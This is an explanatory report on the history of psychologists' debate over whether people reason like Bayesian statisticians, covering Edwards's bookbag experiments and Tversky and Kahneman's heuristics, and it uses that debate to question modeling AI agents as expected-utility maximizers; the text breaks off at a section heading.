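# What the rise and fall of the intuitive-statistician view suggests for modeling AI agents

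## How a mind can be modeled as a statistician or a utility maximizer

Expected-utility theory is a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome, weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. Economists have used the theory for decades to model people. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, have traditionally assumed that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximize expected utility. An AI agent here means an AI system, today usually a language model with tools, that takes actions over several steps. Is expected-utility maximization a good model for forecasting what a capable AI agent will do?

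Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether people can be modeled as statisticians or utility maximizers, and the prevailing answer has changed more than once. This report applies their dispute to AI agents by analogy, and that analogy needs to be justified. The dispute showed that "maximizes" can refer to many different claims, so this section begins by distinguishing them.

### Beliefs and choices

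The model has one part for beliefs and another for choices. The standard for beliefs is Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a piece of evidence should shift an opinion. In odds form it reads

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

where $H$ is a hypothesis, $\neg H$ its negation and $E$ the evidence. The odds on $H$ after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is if $H$ is true than if it is false. Suppose a bag holds nine fair dice and one loaded die that lands on six half the time: if someone draws a die, rolls it once and gets a six, the odds that it is the loaded one go from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of one in four. The intuitive-statistician view is the view that people's judgments under uncertainty come close to probability theory and statistics, this rule included.

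For choices, the expected utility of an act $A$ is

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of a walker deciding about an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has $0.6\times 0+0.4\times 10=4$, so the walker should take it.

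The sizes of the utilities matter, not only their order. If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8, the walker would still rank the three outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella would now have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. A ranking of outcomes therefore doesn't settle what to do under uncertainty. The modeler needs utilities whose differences are meaningful, and it isn't obvious where to get them.

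### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way in 1944. They started from preferences and derived the utilities. Their agent compares lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and its preferences obey four axioms. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents, they come to this:

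- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some gamble between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does when a modeler mixes each of them with the same chance of some third thing C.

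The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Continuity makes it possible to measure utility. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then find the gamble between those two that the person likes exactly as much as Bangkok. If that gamble has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

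Philosophers have disputed all four axioms. Completeness seems doubtful when the options are very different, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. An agent may rank neither option above the other without considering them equally good, in which case its preferences are incomplete. If "prefers" just means "chooses", completeness holds automatically, because the agent has to pick something. Much of the dispute is over what "prefers" means. The usual defense of transitivity is the money pump, in which an agent with intransitive preferences accepts each of a series of trades that together leave it worse off by its own standards. Some people object to continuity by saying they would never risk their lives for ten dollars, but they will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

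The best-known counterexample to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The two problems differ only in a 66% chance that both options share, which pays $2,400 in the first problem and nothing in the second. Independence implies that this shared part should not affect the choice, so no utility function over amounts of money yields both preferences.

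Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, but most real-world options don't. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage addressed this limitation by showing that if an agent's preferences among acts with uncertain consequences satisfy a longer list of axioms, they determine a unique probability function as well as a utility function. An observer could in principle infer both parts of the model, the statistician and the maximizer, from the same preferences.

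### Ought, is, and as if

The theorem is conditional on its axioms, so it leaves open whether any agent's preferences satisfy them, a descriptive question, and whether they ought to, a normative one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates the distinction with arithmetic. Peano's axioms are the normative standard for adding whole numbers, psychology describes how people in fact add, and how to teach a child to add is a prescriptive question that depends on both. A child's writing 7 + 5 = 11 is not evidence against Peano's axioms. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, criticizes those who make the same mistake about decision theory by treating people's violations of its axioms as evidence against it as a standard.

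The slip also occurs in the opposite direction, which matters more for forecasting AI. The claim that a rational agent would satisfy the axioms implies nothing about what a particular machine will do unless we also assume that the machine will be rational in the relevant sense. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* identifies the premise usually used to support this assumption, which is that intelligence implies rationality. The argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility depends largely on premises of that kind.

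An as-if model describes what an agent chooses without implying that the agent computes the model's quantities. A process model describes the steps by which the agent arrives at the choice. Friedman and Savage made the weaker, as-if claim about people in 1948, writing that individuals "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility" (quoted in Moscati 2023, *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*).

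A walker who has never thought about probabilities might take the umbrella whenever the sky is gray. This is a heuristic, a simple rule for choosing that ignores part of the available information. In a town where gray skies usually bring rain, the walker will act the same way nearly every day as someone who calculates expected utility from the utilities above. Expected utility is then a good as-if model of the walker but a false process model. If both move to a town where gray skies seldom bring rain, the calculator will learn the local weather and start leaving the umbrella at home on gray days, while the walker will keep taking it. The process therefore matters even to someone who only cares about behavior, because it determines how behavior changes when the surroundings do.

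Economists and psychologists disagree about whether a model that fits people's choices must also describe how they make them. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-if behavioral economics*, object that the models meant to improve on expected utility often just add parameters until they fit the choice data, and specify no realistic psychological process. Moscati replies that as-if modeling is legitimate science, and that the critics' own heuristic models are also as-if models because they demand too much of the mind to be literally true of it. Both sides accept that a model can fit choices without describing the mechanism that produces them.

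### Three claims about an agent

With these distinctions in hand, "the agent maximizes expected utility" splits into three claims:

1. Some utility function fits the agent's behavior.
2. A simple utility function over outcomes predicts the agent's behavior in new cases.
3. The agent internally computes expected utilities.

Claim 1 is nearly empty if the modeler can describe outcomes as finely as he likes. He can assign a utility of 1 to the exact history of what an agent did and 0 to every other history, and by this method even a rock counts as a utility maximizer. No utility function over money can produce the Allais choices, but a utility function can fit them if "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" counts as a different and worse outcome than plain "nothing". The axioms rule out behavior only once somebody has fixed what counts as an outcome, and fixing it is a large part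 of what makes claim 2 stronger than claim 1.

Claim 2 is the one a forecaster needs. The psychologist Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, points out that many kinds of behavior are consistent with some utility model that still fails to predict them. The way to tell whether a model predicts behavior is out-of-sample testing, in which the modeler fits it to part of the data and tests it on the rest. A utility function fitted to the gray-sky walker's behavior in the rainy town would fail this test in the dry one. The modeler could restore the fit by assuming that the walker has misjudged the local weather, but only after seeing the wrong prediction.

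Even when an agent is close to a utility maximizer, how much an observer can predict from claim 2 depends partly on how much the observer knows about the agent's beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an AI that tells two actions apart only when their expected utilities differ by more than some threshold $\lambda$. An observer who is unsure how this AI models the world can rule out an action only if some alternative beats it by more than $\lambda$ on every world model the observer considers possible. The larger the threshold, or the wider the range of possible world models, the fewer actions the observer can rule out.

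Claim 3 is about process. Moscati describes the steps, following Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century version of the theory. The agent finds the utility of each possible outcome of an option, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. It repeats this for every available option and picks the one with the highest sum. No real machine in a rich environment could follow this procedure literally. *Math for AI safety* (2026) counts the assumption of unbounded computation as a serious drawback of the classical picture, since exact Bayesian updating takes a great deal of computation and the number of possible courses of events grows exponentially. A machine could still approximate the procedure with far less computation.

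Either of claims 2 and 3 can be true of an agent without the other. The gray-sky walker at home satisfies claim 2 as long as the climate stays the same, but it never satisfies claim 3. Another agent might satisfy claim 3 by faithfully computing expected utilities, but from a utility function so intricate, or beliefs so odd, that no outsider could predict what it would do next. Observing an agent in new situations tests claim 2, but testing claim 3 requires some examination of its mechanism.

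### Two ways to miss

An agent may depart from a model in the same way every time or differently each time. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate this in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with teams of five friends at a shooting range, who share a rifle and fire one shot each. One team's shots land close together but well off the bull's-eye, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. Another team's shots scatter widely around the center. It would be much easier to predict where a sixth shot would land for the first team than for the second.

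Statistical bias is the part of an error that repeats across runs or samples, here the distance from the bull's-eye to the average shot. Variance is the part that fluctuates, the average squared distance of the shots from their own average. They add up:

$$\text{mean squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

If five shots land 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 cm to the right of the center, the bias is 4 cm, the variance is 0.4, and the mean squared error is 16.4, nearly all of it from bias. Kahneman and colleagues point out that someone who sees only the back of the target, with no bull's-eye on it, can still measure the scatter but can't measure the bias, because that requires knowing what the shooter was supposed to hit.

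Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) apply the same arithmetic to AI models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. The range example compares five people, whereas they run one fixed model many times on the same task. They define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so the score runs from 0, when the model's errors are entirely consistent, to 1, when they are entirely scatter. They connect bias with the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, as one would expect from a maximizer with the wrong utility function. Error-incoherence differs from incoherence in the decision theorist's sense, which means that an agent's preferences and beliefs violate the axioms of expected-utility theory. For example, a model could give the same wrong answer every time, and so score 0, yet still have circular preferences.

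Psychologists use the term "cognitive bias" for a systematic departure of judgment from a chosen norm, often a rule of probability. Critics can dispute the choice of norm. A person might break a rule of probability in an experiment yet make estimates in daily life that are right on average. By that norm, the person would have a cognitive bias even though the estimates had no statistical bias.

### Where a language model's behavior comes from

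Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and developers adjust its weights to improve its predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or takes actions, and developers score the results with a numerical reward and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

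The second stage, reinforcement learning, is the basis for modeling an agent as a utility maximizer. Hägele and colleagues hold that language models are not optimizers before reinforcement learning and have to be trained to act as optimizers, and *Math for AI safety* notes that the reward function encodes an objective explicitly. But developers use the reward to adjust the model's weights. The finished agent may not have anything like a utility function, and if it does, that function may not resemble the reward. *Math for AI safety* says that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance in AI safety.

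### Three periods in psychology

Gigerenzer's history of the debate about human judgment has roughly three stages. In the 1960s, psychologists who tested people against probability theory were mostly impressed, and the intuitive-statistician view took hold. From the early 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman built the heuristics-and-biases programme, which explains judgment by a few mental shortcuts and the errors they produce. They kept probability theory as the norm and concluded that people fall short of it. In the 1990s, Gigerenzer's own group questioned that norm by proposing ecological rationality, the view that a rule is rational to the degree that it succeeds in the environment where it is used. Resource rationality, the view that a mind makes the best use of limited time and computation, also partly restores the favourable view of human judgment, but it keeps the idea of optimizing,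 which Gigerenzer rejects. His history is best read as what he calls it, the personal view of a contestant.

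## The 1960s evidence that people reason roughly like statisticians

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the phrase "intuitive statistician" to describe perception. People don't perceive the size or distance of an object directly, so the visual system estimates both from cues that are usually but not always right. Brunswik thought it did this by unconsciously working out correlations, much as he did on paper when he analyzed his experiments.

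Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, took up a similar idea for judgment and choice. *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021) traces the research programme to two of his reviews. The first, in 1954, introduced psychologists to theories of decision-making and urged them to test those theories in experiments. Researchers published 139 articles on the subject between 1954 and 1960. In the second, in 1961, Edwards judged that college students are fairly good statisticians, whose answers differ from the correct ones in the proper direction but not always by the proper amount.

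In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Beach reviewed 110 articles reporting more than 160 experiments in which people judged means, proportions, variances and correlations, estimated the probability of compound events, and revised their opinions as evidence came in. People were good at estimating means and proportions. They did worse on variance, because their estimates depended on the mean. *Difficulties in assessing variance, covariance, and correlation* quotes Peterson and Beach's explanation, which compares the top of a forest with the top of a cluttered desk. The forest looks smooth and the desk looks bumpy, although the heights of the trees vary by far more. People seem to judge the standard deviation divided by the mean. That ratio is about 0.05 for trees that average 65 feet with a standard deviation of 3 feet, and 0.75 for objects on a desk that average 4 inches with a standard deviation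 of 3 inches.

According to Lejarraga and Hertwig, Peterson and Beach concluded that psychologists could use probability theory and statistics as "the basis for psychological models" of how people perform in many kinds of inference. This claim is fairly modest, since it makes these theories of correct inference a starting point for describing people. A modeler could accept it as an as-if model without believing that anybody applies Bayes' rule in their head.

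### The bookbag-and-poker-chip experiments

Edwards wanted to know how closely people follow Bayes' rule when they revise an opinion. His group's standard experiment went like this:

1. The experimenter describes two bookbags of 100 poker chips each. One holds 70 red chips and 30 blue, the other 30 red and 70 blue.
2. A coin flip selects one of the bags. The participant doesn't know which, and estimates the probability that it is the mostly red one. The correct answer at this point is 0.5.
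3. The experimenter draws a chip, shows it and puts it back, and the participant revises the estimate.
4. After 12 chips, the experimenter reveals which bag they came from.
5. The procedure starts again with other bags, until the participant has given perhaps hundreds of estimates.

*Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) reports one version of the experiment, in which five students each saw 24 sequences of 20 chips and never learned which bag was the right one. The experimenter chose a bag from ten and told the students how many of the ten were mostly red. If a student's first estimate didn't match that proportion, the experimenter explained why it should, so that everyone started from the same prior.

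Suppose the 12 chips turn out to be 8 red and 4 blue. Each red chip is 7/3 times as probable if the bag is the mostly red one, so it multiplies the odds on that bag by 7/3. Each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7. Four of the red chips cancel the four blue ones, and with even prior odds we get

$$\frac{P(\text{mostly red}\mid 8\text{ red},4\text{ blue})}{P(\text{mostly blue}\mid 8\text{ red},4\text{ blue})}=\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{8-4}\approx 29.6$$

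This is a probability of $29.6/30.6$, or about 0.97. Only the difference between the numbers of red and blue chips matters, so four red chips and no blue ones would be equally strong evidence.

The typical intuitive answer to this problem is 70% or 80%, according to a report by Edwards cited in *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* (Benjamin, 2019). People update toward the correct bag, but by much less than Bayes' rule requires. Edwards called this conservatism.

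Edwards had first seen conservatism in a much harder task. Students watched points accumulate on a display resembling a radar screen and judged which of four hypotheses the points supported, with 48 probabilities in front of them. Edwards's group suspected that the students were conservative because the task was difficult, so they designed the bookbag version to be as simple as possible. Conservatism was somewhat weaker there but still substantial. When Bayes' rule gave a probability above 0.999, the students' estimates were between 0.80 and 0.90. The one exception was that people tended to revise too much when each piece of evidence was nearly worthless.

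### How to measure conservatism

Edwards's group modeled conservatism by supposing that a person raises the likelihood ratio to a power $c$ below one before applying Bayes' rule. In logarithms, this means that the person gives the evidence a reduced weight:

$$\log(\text{reported odds})=\log(\text{prior odds})+c\,\log(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

If $c=1$, the person follows Bayes' rule, and if $c=0$, the person ignores the evidence. With even priors the first term on the right is zero, which makes $c$ easy to find. An answer of 0.75 to the problem above means reported odds of 3 to 1, so

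$$c=\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 29.6}=\frac{1.10}{3.39}\approx 0.32$$

Such a person needs about three chips to move as far as one chip should move them. An answer of 0.70 gives a weight of exactly 1/4, because all 12 chips have then moved the person only as far as a single red chip should. An answer of 0.80 gives a weight of 0.41. These figures fit the rule of thumb in *Conservatism in human information processing*, Edwards's 1968 summary of the research, that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should.

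The weight varied considerably with the person and the way of answering. In another experiment in the 1965 report, five students answered by distributing 100 washers over two pegs, and their weights ranged from about 0.15 to 0.31. Ten others stated odds, either aloud or on a logarithmic scale, and some had weights of 0.6 or more.

Benjamin later pooled the bookbag experiments that reported enough detail. In 147 problems with even priors where participants saw the whole sample at once, the average weight was 0.20 overall and 0.38 in the experiments that paid people for accuracy. Where participants revised their estimates after each chip, it was 0.35 overall and 0.53 with payment. So conservatism has held up in experiments, although its size depends on the conditions.

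Edwards stressed that people's revisions were orderly and usually proportional to the numbers from Bayes' theorem. Four of his five students in the bookbag experiment answered very consistently, so a modeler could predict their error and correct for it. But a commander or a doctor who gave evidence a weight of 0.3, about a third of its proper weight, would still make serious mistakes.

### Three explanations of conservatism

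Three people could all answer 0.75 for different reasons. The first misjudges what the bags are likely to produce. The true probability of getting 8 red chips in 12 is 0.231 from the mostly red bag and 0.008 from the mostly blue one. If this person thinks the figure for the mostly blue bag is 0.077, applying Bayes' rule perfectly will give odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. The second person knows how much evidence each chip provides but combines the evidence badly. The third believes the probability is 0.97 but is reluctant to give such an extreme answer. Psychologists called these explanations misperception, misaggregation and response bias.

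The best evidence for misperception comes from experiments that asked people about samples as well as bags. Peterson and two colleagues had 24 undergraduates judge which bag various samples came from, then estimate how often each bag would produce each possible sample. The students overestimated how often unlikely samples of five or eight chips occur. When the experimenters put these estimates into Bayes' rule, they got nearly the same answers as the students had given about the bags. Beach and a colleague found a similar match in 17 people who placed bets. The main difficulty, as Benjamin points out, is that people are also conservative after a single chip. It is hard to believe that someone who has just heard that 70% of the chips are red misjudges the chance of drawing a red one.

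Edwards favored misaggregation, the view that people understand what each observation means but fail when they have to combine several. In some experiments, participants supplied their own likelihoods, such as how probable a certain reconnaissance report would be if war were impending, and their conclusions were still weaker than Bayes' rule implied. This demonstrates misaggregation only if we take the participants' figures at face value. If they were unsure of their likelihoods, or thought that the reports overlapped, a more cautious conclusion could be correct.

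The US Air Force was funding Edwards's research, and he used this account to propose a system in which human experts would judge how strongly each item of information bore on each hypothesis, and a computer would combine their judgments by Bayes' rule. He complained that existing command systems still showed the information to the commander and let him decide, as in the time of Alexander the Great.

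Du Charme (1969) defended the third account in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*. In his experiments, people saw numbers drawn from one of two overlapping bell curves and stated the odds that the numbers came from one curve rather than the other. When the correct log odds were between −1 and +1, their answers were nearly correct. Their answers were too conservative only outside that range, even after a single number. Misaggregation doesn't predict this pattern, because it should make answers too conservative within the range as well.

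But response bias can't be the whole explanation. If people merely report less extreme answers than they believe, they should give the same answer to two problems with the same correct answer. Samples of 3 red chips out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9 and 10 out of 17 are equally strong evidence, because each has three more red chips than blue. In an experiment with samples like these, people gave less extreme answers for the larger ones. The experiment on ways of answering also suggests that response bias is only part of the explanation, because students who stated odds, which have no upper limit, were still conservative, though less so than those who used a scale from 0 to 1.

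Benjamin finds some evidence for each of the three explanations, and random error in people's answers may also contribute. The explanations have different implications for the intuitive-statistician view. If misperception is right, people reason as Bayes' rule prescribes, but from false premises. If response bias is right, their beliefs may be close to correct, and they make the error when reporting them. Misaggregation is the only explanation in which people fail at the step Bayes' rule describes. A researcher who records only the answer of 0.75 can't tell which explanation is right.

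### When a correction factor rescues a norm

The weight $c$ allowed Edwards to keep Bayes' rule as a description of people who didn't obey it. Adding such a weight can be good science, but it can also make the model impossible to refute. For any single problem with informative evidence and even priors, a modeler can fit any answer between 0 and 1 by setting $c$ to the log odds of that answer divided by the log odds of the correct answer. An answer of 0.5 gets a weight of zero, and an answer favoring the wrong bag gets a negative weight. If the modeler may choose a new weight for each problem, the model rules out nothing, and neither does the claim that some utility function fits an agent's behavior.

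Things change once the modeler estimates $c$ on one problem and keeps it for the others. Someone who answers 0.75 after 8 red chips and 4 blue should then give these answers for the same pair of bags:

| Red chips minus blue chips | Bayes' rule | Weight fixed at 0.32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

Some of these predictions are false. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found that conservatism didn't depend on the prior probabilities and stayed constant as the data accumulated, as a fixed weight requires. But it was weaker when each chip was less informative, so a weight estimated with one pair of bags won't carry over exactly to another. The constancy over amounts of data hasn't held up well either. Benjamin found nine papers that varied only the size of a sample shown all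 at once, and in every one the weight was smaller for larger samples. For a single draw, the average weight in his pooled data was 0.70. With the bags above, that would mean an answer of 0.64 after one red chip, rather than 0.57.

A modeler could let $c$ vary with the sample size, the bags and the response scale. But if the values come from the answers the model is supposed to explain, each new adjustment makes the model harder to refute. A correction justifies keeping the norm when the modeler can determine its size independently of the errors it corrects, as in Peterson's experiment. He and his colleagues measured what their students believed about samples, and those beliefs accounted for the conclusions the students had drawn about bags, without an adjustable weight.

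Edwards's group called the fixed-weight model "far too crude to be plausible" in their 1965 report, even though it fitted the data as well as the scatter allowed. Edwards (1971) went further in *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing*, where he suspected that the field's successful models describe tasks, not people. If he was right, a good fit in the bookbag task is weak evidence about how the same person will reason elsewhere.

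### From tools to theories

Gigerenzer (1991), in *From Tools to Theories*, argues that psychologists got the idea that people reason like statisticians from their own working methods. In his view, a tool that scientists use routinely suggests new theories to them, and once a whole community knows the tool, its members are ready to accept those theories.

Much of his evidence is that theories of the mind as a statistician appeared soon after psychologists widely adopted statistics themselves. Bayes' theorem dates from 1763, and astronomers were using significance tests in the nineteenth century, but experimental psychologists took little interest in such methods before 1940. By 1955, more than 80% of the experimental articles in leading psychology journals used inferential statistics. In 1954 Tanner and Swets proposed that a person listening for a faint tone decides between "signal" and "noise"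 the way a statistician decides between two hypotheses. In 1967 Harold Kelley proposed that ordinary people find the causes of events by a kind of analysis of variance, which by then was used in about 70% of experimental articles.

Gigerenzer also looks for cases in which somebody had the idea too early. One is Brunswik, who modeled the mind on correlation, the tool of a rival school of psychologists. Experimenters rejected the analogy, and one of them, Ernest Hilgard, called correlation "an instrument of the devil". The other is L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 published a model of perceptual judgment that was mathematically equivalent to the later theory of signal detection. He never described the perceiver as a statistician weighing two kinds of error against each other, although later readers saw this as a very small step from his model.

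The argument is persuasive as history, but it rests on few cases. Gigerenzer knew of only one early analogy and one early model, and he limits the thesis to a particular group of cognitive theories. Edwards fits the first part of the thesis better than the second. In 1963, while he was studying the mind as a conservative Bayesian, he and two colleagues recommended that psychologists analyze their own data with Bayesian statistics. But Lejarraga and Hertwig note that the recommendation failed, and that experimenters' habits began to change only about four decades later. Psychologists thus took up a Bayesian model of the mind without adopting Bayesian statistics as a tool, so familiarity with the tool can't explain why they took up the model.

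Gigerenzer himself says that a theory isn't false because it began as a tool. The bookbag experiments could have shown that people's revisions of their probability estimates bear no relation to Bayes' rule, but they didn't. The tool did influence what researchers chose to measure. Conservatism is a deviation from Bayes' rule, so nobody could have discovered it without first computing the Bayesian answer.

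Gigerenzer's examples come from psychology and the older sciences, but his thesis may also apply to AI. Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning use the mathematics of reward maximization every day, so a maximizer is a natural first model of the agent that training produces. Their familiarity with the mathematics would make this model attractive even if it were inaccurate.

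## The 1970s case that people use heuristics instead

Edwards treated people's errors as a fault in an otherwise Bayesian process. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman thought people were using a different process. Their 1974 summary of the case, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, contains a problem that distinguishes the two views. An urn holds red and white balls, two-thirds of one color and one-third of the other. One person draws 5 balls and gets 4 red and 1 white, while another draws 20 and gets 12 red and 8 white. Who has the better evidence that the urn is mostly red?

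As with the bookbags, only the surplus of red over white matters, and each surplus red ball doubles the odds. The first person should give odds of $2^3$, or 8 to 1, and the second $2^4$, or 16 to 1. Most people think the first sample is much stronger evidence, apparently because 80% of its balls are red, compared with 60% in the second.

A fixed value of Edwards's weight $c$ can't produce this ranking, since $16^c$ is larger than $8^c$ for any positive $c$. Results like this led Kahneman and Tversky to remark in 1972 that man "is not Bayesian at all". The remark was a reasonable conjecture about people's mental processes, but it describes their orderly revisions in the bookbag experiments less accurately.

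### Representativeness

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people often judge the probability that a thing belongs to a class, or that a process produced it, by how closely it resembles that class or process. They called this the representativeness heuristic. Resemblance is often a good guide to probability, but it isn't affected by some things that affect probability, such as sample size. Tversky and Kahneman told 95 undergraduates about a town with two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. They asked which hospital would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies born were boys. Fifty-three students answered that the numbers would be about the same, 21 chose the larger hospital, and 21 chose the smaller. The smaller hospital is the right answer, because it should have about 55 such days a year and the larger one about 25.

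Another is the base rate, or how common each class is. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, wrote a sketch of a graduate student called Tom W., who is orderly, rather dull and fond of corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to their typical student. A second group, of 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in them. The two average rankings correlated at 0.97. More than 95% of the second group thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although people asked to guess the sizes of the fields estimated that humanities and education was about three times as large as computer science.

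The students didn't think the sketch was informative enough to outweigh those odds, since they guessed that predictions from such personality tests would be right only 23% of the time. But the correct answer for Tom W. is unknown, so their predictions could still be defended. The engineer–lawyer problem is the better experiment for this reason.

In that problem, the experimenters told 85 people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told 86 others that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. Let $R$ be a description's likelihood ratio for engineers against lawyers. Nobody knows $R$, but it cancels when we compare the posterior odds in the two groups:

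$$\frac{O_{70}}{O_{30}}=\frac{(70/30)\times R}{(30/70)\times R}=\frac{49}{9}\approx 5.44$$

If a description leads people in the 30-engineer group to answer 50%, the other group should answer about 84%. Averaged over the five descriptions, the actual answers were 50% and 55%. That difference is statistically significant, so people didn't ignore the base rates entirely, but the second group's odds were only about 1.2 times the first group's.

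One description, of a man called Dick, contained nothing relevant to his profession, and the median answer in both groups was 50%. When the experimenters asked about a man chosen at random and gave no description, the groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. People evidently knew how to use a base rate, but stopped doing so once they had something to read about the man. Edwards's model cannot explain the answers about Dick. A worthless description has a likelihood ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero, and zero multiplied by any weight is zero, so under the model people should have stayed at 30% or 70% however badly they weighed the evidence.

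### Availability

People who use availability judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter. But words that begin with K come to mind much more easily than words like "acknowledge", and 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. The median estimate for every letter was that it appeared twice as often in first place as in third.

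Another experiment measured ease of recall directly. People listened to a list of names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Some listeners wrote down the names they remembered, on average 12.3 of the more famous ones and 8.4 of the rest. Others judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of 99 wrongly picked the sex with the more famous names.

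Like resemblance, ease of recall is usually informative, because people remember common things more easily than rare ones. People are also good at judging how easily they can recall things. When people had seven seconds to estimate how many flowers or Russian novelists they could list in two minutes, their estimates correlated at 0.93 with the numbers people actually listed.

### Anchoring and adjustment

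People sometimes estimate a quantity by starting from a number and adjusting it, usually by too little. In the best-known demonstration, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. The subjects then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

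The starting point can also come from the person's own unfinished arithmetic. High-school students had five seconds to estimate either $8\times7\times6\times5\times4\times3\times2\times1$ or the same product written from 1 up to 8. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, which gives a higher starting point when the product begins with 8. Tversky and Kahneman first published this result in their paper on availability, and a year later used it to illustrate anchoring. Their explanation hardly changed, but moving the result from one heuristic to another suggests that the boundaries between the heuristics were rather loose.

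### Linda

Critics could dispute the base-rate problems by questioning what the subjects believed about the evidence. In the early 1980s Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated an error that doesn't depend on such beliefs. They told subjects that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that she majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

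Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first, whatever Linda is like. This is the conjunction rule, $P(A\&B)\le P(B)$, and breaking it in a direct comparison is the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, went through what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to obey it:

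| Version of the problem | People | Share committing the fallacy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

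The fall from 82% to 57% suggests that some people took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, but a similar experiment with physicians makes it hard to explain the whole effect this way. The physicians ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone in a patient with a blood clot in the lung. Across five such problems, the average rate of this error was 91%. Of the 62 physicians asked how they had read the question, 60 had understood that the patient might have other symptoms too.

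The rate also depended heavily on the problem. In a question about heart attacks among men in a health survey, it fell from 65% to 25% when the experimenters asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages. Gigerenzer later made this observation central to his criticism.

### From errors to a mental process

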